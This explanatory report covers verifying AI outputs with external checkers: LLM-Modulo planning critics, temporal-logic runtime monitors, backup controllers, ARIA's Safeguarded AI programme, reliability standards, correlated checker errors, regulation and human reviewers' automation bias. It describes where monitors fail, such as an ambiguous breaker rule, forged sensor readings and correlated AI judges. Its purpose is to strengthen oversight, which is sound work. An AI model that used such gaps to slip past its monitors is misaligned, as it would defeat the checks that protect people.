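*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system in which a language model suggests a plan and a set of external "critics" checks it. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether the steps are possible and the resources sufficient. Soft critics judge style or preference, and can themselves be language models. If a hard critic rejects the plan, the model gets feedback, ranging from "try again" to a full list of errors. The system returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

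Experts review the action descriptions once for each type of task, and the user helps complete each problem description, but nobody has to supervise the retries.

Only about 12% of GPT-4's unaided plans ran without errors and reached the goal. With feedback from VAL, a standard plan checker, success within 15 rounds rose to 82% in Blocks World, where the task is to stack blocks in a given arrangement, and 70% in Logistics. When the researchers disguised the names of the blocks and actions, which does not affect ordinary planning software, success reached only about 10%. These results are now out of date because models have improved greatly, though the design is less dated than the claim in the paper's title.

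Even with the disguised names, any plan the system returned was correct according to the description of the actions that VAL used, because a sound checker rejects every incorrect plan, however many times the system retries. Self-criticism does not give this guarantee. In an earlier test on colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, GPT-4 did worse when it checked its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them.

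Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can solve. The language model is more useful when a problem is too varied to state in a planner's formal language. The critics may then check only part of the problem, as in NASA mission planning, where each critic can at best report that it found no problem with the plan.

Bhat and colleagues, including Kambhampati, built a newer version that checks the model while it is still reasoning. A copy of the model periodically extracts the current state from the reasoning so far, and code checks it. If the code finds a violation, the system discards everything written since that point and resumes with feedback. Actions that change something must wait for approval. After five failed corrections, the system returns "No solution". On a telecom customer-service test, a small model's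 success rate rose from 32% to 87%.

The language model can still extract the state wrongly. A machine's sensors could report much of it directly, but sensors can be faulty too.

### A rule about a breaker

A plan checker needs the whole plan in advance, but a grid controller issues commands indefinitely. Engineers therefore also write rules in temporal logic, which describes how a system's state may change over time. Take the rule "once a crew has gone out, the breaker stays open until the crew has reported clear". In linear temporal logic it becomes

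G (sent → (open W clear)).

G means "always", and the arrow means "if … then". W, or "weak until", means the breaker must stay open until the crew reports clear, or forever if no report comes.

Suppose the control room sends a crew at 9:05 and the model commands the breaker to close at 9:40. A runtime monitor, a program that checks each command before passing it on, blocks the command because "open" would become false before "clear" became true. The crew reports clear at 9:55. If the model repeats the command at 9:56, the monitor lets it through.

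The ordinary "until" would also require the crew to report eventually. A monitor can't enforce that by blocking commands, because a crew that hasn't yet reported may still do so.

The formula also has a dangerous gap. If two crews are on the line, a report from either one makes "clear" true, so the monitor could apply the rule correctly and still let the breaker close while the other crew is working. A safe version needs a separate signal for each crew.

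Translating such rules automatically is hard. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a system on more than 200,000 requirements from fields including aerospace, robotics and medical devices. Software checked that each formula could be satisfied and was not trivially true. On new requirements, 86% of the formulas passed, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference translation, so more than half passed both checks and still differed from the reference. The system uses a fairly small, old language model, and a newer one would probably translate better. But the two checks would still miss the same kinds of error, including the one in the faulty two-crew rule, which passes both.

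### Backup controllers

Blocking a command is enough when doing nothing is safe, as when a breaker is left open. A car at speed keeps moving if a monitor blocks its steering command, so something else has to take control. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes a design with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. Engineers certify the combined behaviour of all three. The main controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the backup is simple enough to analyse and the monitor has to give it control while it can still prevent an accident.

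Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its backup controller can brake at 5 m/s². It needs

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. If the handover takes up to half a second, the car covers another 10 metres, so the monitor must act at least 50 metres before a stationary obstacle. On an icy road, where the brakes manage only 2 m/s², the distance is 110 metres. A proof that 50 metres is enough remains valid for dry roads, but the car will still hit the obstacle on ice.

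*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore proposes that monitors in self-driving cars also check whether the assumptions behind the proof still hold. If they don't, the car takes a backup action that satisfies a smaller set of safety rules under weaker assumptions. For instance, a monitor that can't confirm the road is dry could use the 110-metre limit. This is safer, but the car will brake for many obstacles that the main controller would have avoided.

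Engineers using this design do not have to prove that the main controller is safe, but they still have to trust the monitor, the backup controller, the sensors and the description of how the car responds.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose 17 authors include David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, extends this approach to AI systems in general. It calls for three components:

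- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Without a world model, a verifier can check what a system outputs but not what happens as a result.

The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide. For world models, the lowest grade is having none. Trained simulators that nobody can inspect rank higher, and the top grades go to models that experts have fully audited or that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal tests to methods that give a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which can be zero relative to the world model.

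Nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, so the paper suggests that the world model allow a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier prove safety for all of them. If the set includes everything a person could really do, the proof covers whatever happens. But if the set is too broad, the specification may be impossible to meet. For example, a robot may never be able to guarantee that it will avoid contact with a person who might run at it from any direction at any speed.

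### What Britain has funded

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

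ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 projects on the underlying theory. Nine teams worked on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA had set aside £5.4 million for this first phase of applications and planned to spend another £8.4 million on a second (ARIA, 2024).

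The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning and redirected the money to tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped the second phase of physical applications and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

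Ammann also concludes in the programme thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. A call that closed in July offered teams building verified security software £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA later invited further proposals on a rolling basis, before it had announced the winners. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

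ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress and does not report that the physical projects failed, so its decision is not evidence against the approach. Physical control remains a later goal in Ammann's thesis. But the cancelled phase could have produced the evidence supporters most need, a working machine whose guarantee held up in use.

### The objection that the model is not the world

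In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%, assuming the other causes stayed the same.

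Dickson adds that many of the systems that matter most are too complicated to model, and that nobody could measure their starting state in enough detail. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly estimates in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

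In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who has co-written a proposal for provably safe systems, replies that engineers don't need to verify existing systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Omohundro adds that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. Another commenter answers that engineers mostly rely on measurements at the scale they work at, and overbuild systems to suppress effects they can't model.

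Dickson's virus example also poses a harder problem than the one supporters propose to solve. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking an order against known sequences does not require simulating a body, but it could miss a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed.

The paper's more general reply is that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps in the model, and that the chance of the model being wrong at any step, if it has been right so far, is at most ε. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least

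(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a controller that acts once a second and an ε of one in a million, this comes to 91.7% over a day and 7.5% over 30 days. The true figures may be much higher, since an error in the model need not cause an accident. But a useful guarantee over a long period requires either an extremely accurate model or regular checks that its assumptions still hold.

Engineers have to estimate ε from measurements and past experience because no proof can supply it. As with conformal prediction, the estimate is useful only if the future resembles the past. Dickson is therefore right that the result is partly an estimate. The paper replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a monitor can test explicit assumptions while the machine is running.

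The paper also argues that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because the AI's knowledge might be in a form that people can't inspect, and a clumsy system can cause an accident without an accurate world model.

### The narrow case: a power grid

A grid suits this approach fairly well because engineers know the physics and already measure the main quantities. Britain's grid runs at about 50 hertz (Hz), and its frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Let x be the deviation from 50 Hz, and suppose that a controller brings it partly back every second, so that

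new x = 0.8x + d,

where d is the disturbance from changes in supply and demand. Suppose also that d is never more than 0.04 Hz in either direction, and that the specification requires x to stay within 0.5 Hz of zero.

A short certificate proves that it does. If x is between −0.2 and 0.2, its next value is at most 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.2 in either direction, so a deviation that starts in this range never leaves it. The range works like a loop invariant in a program. The hope in Ammann's thesis is that AI will find similar certificates for systems far too complicated for people to analyse by hand, and that a small trusted program will check them.

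Suppose that a large power station fails and d becomes −0.12 Hz every second. Starting from exactly 50 Hz, the deviation passes the 0.5 Hz limit after nine seconds. The certificate was correct for the model, but the model did not include this failure. A monitor could detect the problem after one second, because the frequency would have dropped by 0.12 Hz, more than the 0.04 Hz maximum in the model. A backup controller would then have about eight seconds to act, for example by disconnecting some customers.

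Real grids have many more variables, but operators have long records of past failures that they can use to estimate how often the assumptions do not hold. An attacker who forged the frequency readings could still defeat both the controller and the monitor.

The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, an ARIA project that ran from February 2025 to May 2026, aimed to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries with AI agents that learn by trial and error. According to the project's description, the industry had not adopted such agents because they lacked safety guarantees.

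### The broad case: a household robot

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also gives the example of a robot that cleans rooms, fetches things and moves around people without harming them. Engineers could probably prove that its arm never moves faster than 25 centimetres a second when its sensors detect a person within a metre. The proof would rely on a model of the motors and joints, and on the sensors detecting the person.

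"No harm comes to humans" is harder to specify than a speed limit. A robot that obeys the speed limit could still hand scalding soup to a toddler, leave a box on the stairs or bring someone the wrong pills. Engineers could write a rule for each of these, but the list would never be complete. The paper acknowledges that "harm" is vague and that any simpler substitute is open to Goodhart's law, meaning that a system optimized to meet the substitute could still cause harm.

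The probabilistic reply is also weaker here. Homes vary far more than the operating conditions of a single grid, and nobody has decades of records on how robots behave in them, so any value of ε for "no harm" would be largely a guess. Dickson's objection therefore succeeds against the general promise but is much weaker against the speed limit.

Backup control is harder too. Stopping is usually safe for a robot sweeping the floor, but not for one lifting somebody out of bed. Its backup controller would have to lower the person gently, and proving that it could would require a model of how a frightened person might move.

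## How reliable critical settings require a checker to be

The makers of a robot or a grid controller have to decide how often it may fail. Aviation engineers decided this for aircraft systems decades ago by requiring more harmful failures to be rarer. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on large aircraft from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives these limits.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
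|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure. The goal is for all of an aircraft's systems together to cause less than one accident per 10 million hours. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, so the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate.

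IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) sets out their limits.

| Level | Failures per hour, for a function in continuous use | Failures per demand, for a function used only when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
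| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The last column is for functions that a plant needs at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. A checker that has to stop a language model's mistakes every few hours should be judged by the middle column, even though the last one looks easy to meet.

### From failures per hour to false approvals

Suppose a model sends a machine one command a minute, and 1% of its commands are dangerous. If the checker wrongly approves a share f of the dangerous ones, they get through at a rate of

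60 × 0.01 × f = 0.6f per hour.

Amazon's service approved 1.8% of the wrong answers in its researchers' test. If f were that high, a dangerous command would get through about every four days. If each of those commands caused an accident, f would have to be below 1 in 60,000 to meet SIL 1, and below 1 in 600 million to meet the aviation limit for catastrophic failures. A better model or a backup controller would loosen these limits, but the checker would still have to be far better than any statistical checker described so far.

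### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This drops to 5% when np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that

p is at most about 3/n.

The rule gives 15% for a method with no failures in 20 cases, close to the exact figure of 14% for the entailment graphs. A tester would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to show a rate of one failure per billion hours. In the example above, the checker would have to reject 180,000 dangerous commands in a row to support a claim of SIL 1, and 1.8 billion to support the aviation figure.

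Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA study by Butler and Finelli, used data on one small program to predict how its failure rate would fall as programmers removed bugs. The program would have reached the required rate after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

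A computer can test a checker much faster than an aircraft can accumulate flight hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing at ten inputs a second could in theory show reliability in the aviation range for a system that receives only one input a month. But the correct verdict must be known for every test. A program can plant errors in correct outputs, as researchers did with legal citations, to produce millions that are known to be wrong, but the resulting bound covers only errors like the planted ones.

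Ladkin gives two further conditions for such statistics: the test inputs must have the same distribution as those in later use, and the testers must notice every failure. A hidden dependency can violate the first condition. The developers of one critical program assured its assessors that it did not use GPS in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Counting failures during operation would not have revealed this dependency unless somebody had jammed GPS during that time.

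### Redundancy and correlated errors

Since testing can't establish such low rates, engineers use the aircraft's design to argue that it is safe. The FAA tells them to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the aircraft survives. They use backups, keep them physically separate, and leave safety margins. The FAA also warns that a calculation alone generally can't show that a catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable", because the calculation is uncertain.

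Software needs a different argument from hardware because it doesn't wear out. A fault is there from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. IEC 61508 therefore sets its numerical targets for whole safety functions and has none for software alone. Developers instead have to show that they looked systematically for mistakes in the requirements, design and code. A proof that a checker is sound fits well into this argument because it covers inputs that nobody has tested.

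Redundancy can produce very low failure rates from ordinary parts. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that run once a second and vote. Each fails on one run in a million. If they fail independently, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 10⁻⁸ per hour.

If all three always fail on the same inputs, voting does not improve reliability, and the system fails about once every 12 days. Real programs fall between this case and full independence. Knight and Leveson had programmers independently write 27 versions of one program, then ran each version on a million inputs. Far more errors coincided than would be expected if the versions had failed independently.

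The same arithmetic applies to two checkers that must both approve an output. If each wrongly approves a share f of the wrong outputs, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both approve a share of

f² + ρf(1 − f).

If two checkers each have a false-approval rate of 1% and their errors are independent, both wrongly approve the same output 0.01% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the average researchers found among three AI judges, the rate is 0.56%. The second checker then removes less than half of the first one's false approvals, whereas an independent checker would remove 99%.

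Testing cannot rule out a small correlation either. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, the calculated rate of coincident failures is about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the true rate is 10⁻⁷. Even at the true rate, a coincident failure would probably not occur in a 100-year test. The FAA deals with this by requiring the applicant to show that failures are independent. Otherwise, they count as a single failure. By that standard, two language models with similar training would count as one checker. It would be much easier to justify counting a language model and a mechanical limit on the machine's speed as two checkers.

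### What European law asks

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists credit scoring and safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery as examples. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout their lives, and their makers must state the accuracy in the instructions. The article sets no number comparable to those in aviation, so a system that is right 95% of the time could comply in one setting but not in another.

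These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in June postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, but left the main obligations unchanged (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the amendment only delayed them.

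The Act does not let a checker replace human oversight. Article 14 requires that people can understand, override and stop a high-risk system, and that they stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. But it doesn't generally require a person to approve every output, so a company could let a checker pass routine cases while staff supervise. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where, with limited exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

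### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asks for "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective for its intended use. It too sets no general error rate for AI. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors, provided that they can review the basis of its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on the software. An AI checker that only returned "approved" would have trouble meeting this condition, but one that showed the relevant passage in the patient's record might.

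The FDA allows a machine to decide alone in narrow cases. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and decides whether to refer the patient, without a doctor interpreting the images. In a study of 900 patients, it detected 87.4% of those with more than mild disease. It missed about one in eight, which would be unacceptable for an aircraft's controls. But the disease usually develops slowly, patients can return for another test, and many would otherwise not have been tested. The evidence concerned one fixed task with a known right answer, so the authorisation sets no precedent for a checker of free-text discharge summaries.

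### Aviation's rules for machine learning

Aviation comes closest to a general rule on when automated checking is enough. Its main standard for conventional software, DO-178C, lets a tool replace a manual review if the developer has qualified the tool, meaning shown that it is dependable enough for that purpose. A supplement lets formal proofs replace some tests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI tools. A tool may not need qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. When the verification is automatic, people are relying on the checker, so by the same reasoning the checker would need qualification too.

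Neural networks are hard to qualify with existing methods. One standard measure of a software test is how much of the code it runs. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100%. It also reports that EASA will at first exclude machine learning from the two most demanding levels of software assurance, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The FAA has agreed how the manufacturer Collins Aerospace can show compliance for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes, but the pilot makes the decision and a bad suggestion does little harm. A checker written as ordinary code avoids much of this difficulty, even if it checks a neural network's output.

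The European rules are not final. Comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026, and a second proposal will adapt it to particular parts of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The first proposal leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

### Who is liable for a false approval

Courts have rarely ruled on checkers themselves, but they have generally held the user or the company responsible for what AI produces. The person who signs a court filing is responsible for its citations, even if software approved them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A checker's approval would probably not have helped the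 airline, because the passenger would still have received false information.

The company that sold the checker may also be liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or property damage from a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so a bank that lost money through a false approval would have to rely on its contract with the supplier. Such contracts often limit what the supplier pays.

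### Cases that go back to people

Abstention protects against false approvals, but someone has to review the answers the checker declines to judge. Suppose a company produces 10,000 answers a day, 95% of them correct, and a person needs two minutes to review one.

| Checker's behaviour | Answers for review | Reviewers needed (eight-hour shifts) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on 20%, like MEDIC at Amazon Pharmacy | 2,000 | 8 |
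| Approves as rarely as Amazon's policy service at its strictest | about 8,600 | 36 |
| No checker | 10,000 | 42 |

The second checker reduces the number of reviewers needed only from 42 to 36, unless the system can repair some of the rejected answers itself. The cases sent back to reviewers may also take longer than average, because checkers tend to abstain on difficult ones.

People could instead review the approved answers as a second safeguard, but the checker's verdict influences them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A reviewer who sees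 a checker's approval first is in a similar position, so the person's errors are correlated with the machine's, just as the errors of two AI judges are correlated.

A good checker also makes errors rare, and people are bad at spotting rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched simulated luggage scans for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the scans contained one, but 30% when only one scan in 100 did. Airports counter this by inserting fake images of weapons into the scans that security staff see. A hospital could similarly insert known errors into approved summaries and remove them before anyone uses the text. This would also show what share of the errors its reviewers catch. Reviewers could also judge a random sample of answers before seeing the checker's verdict.
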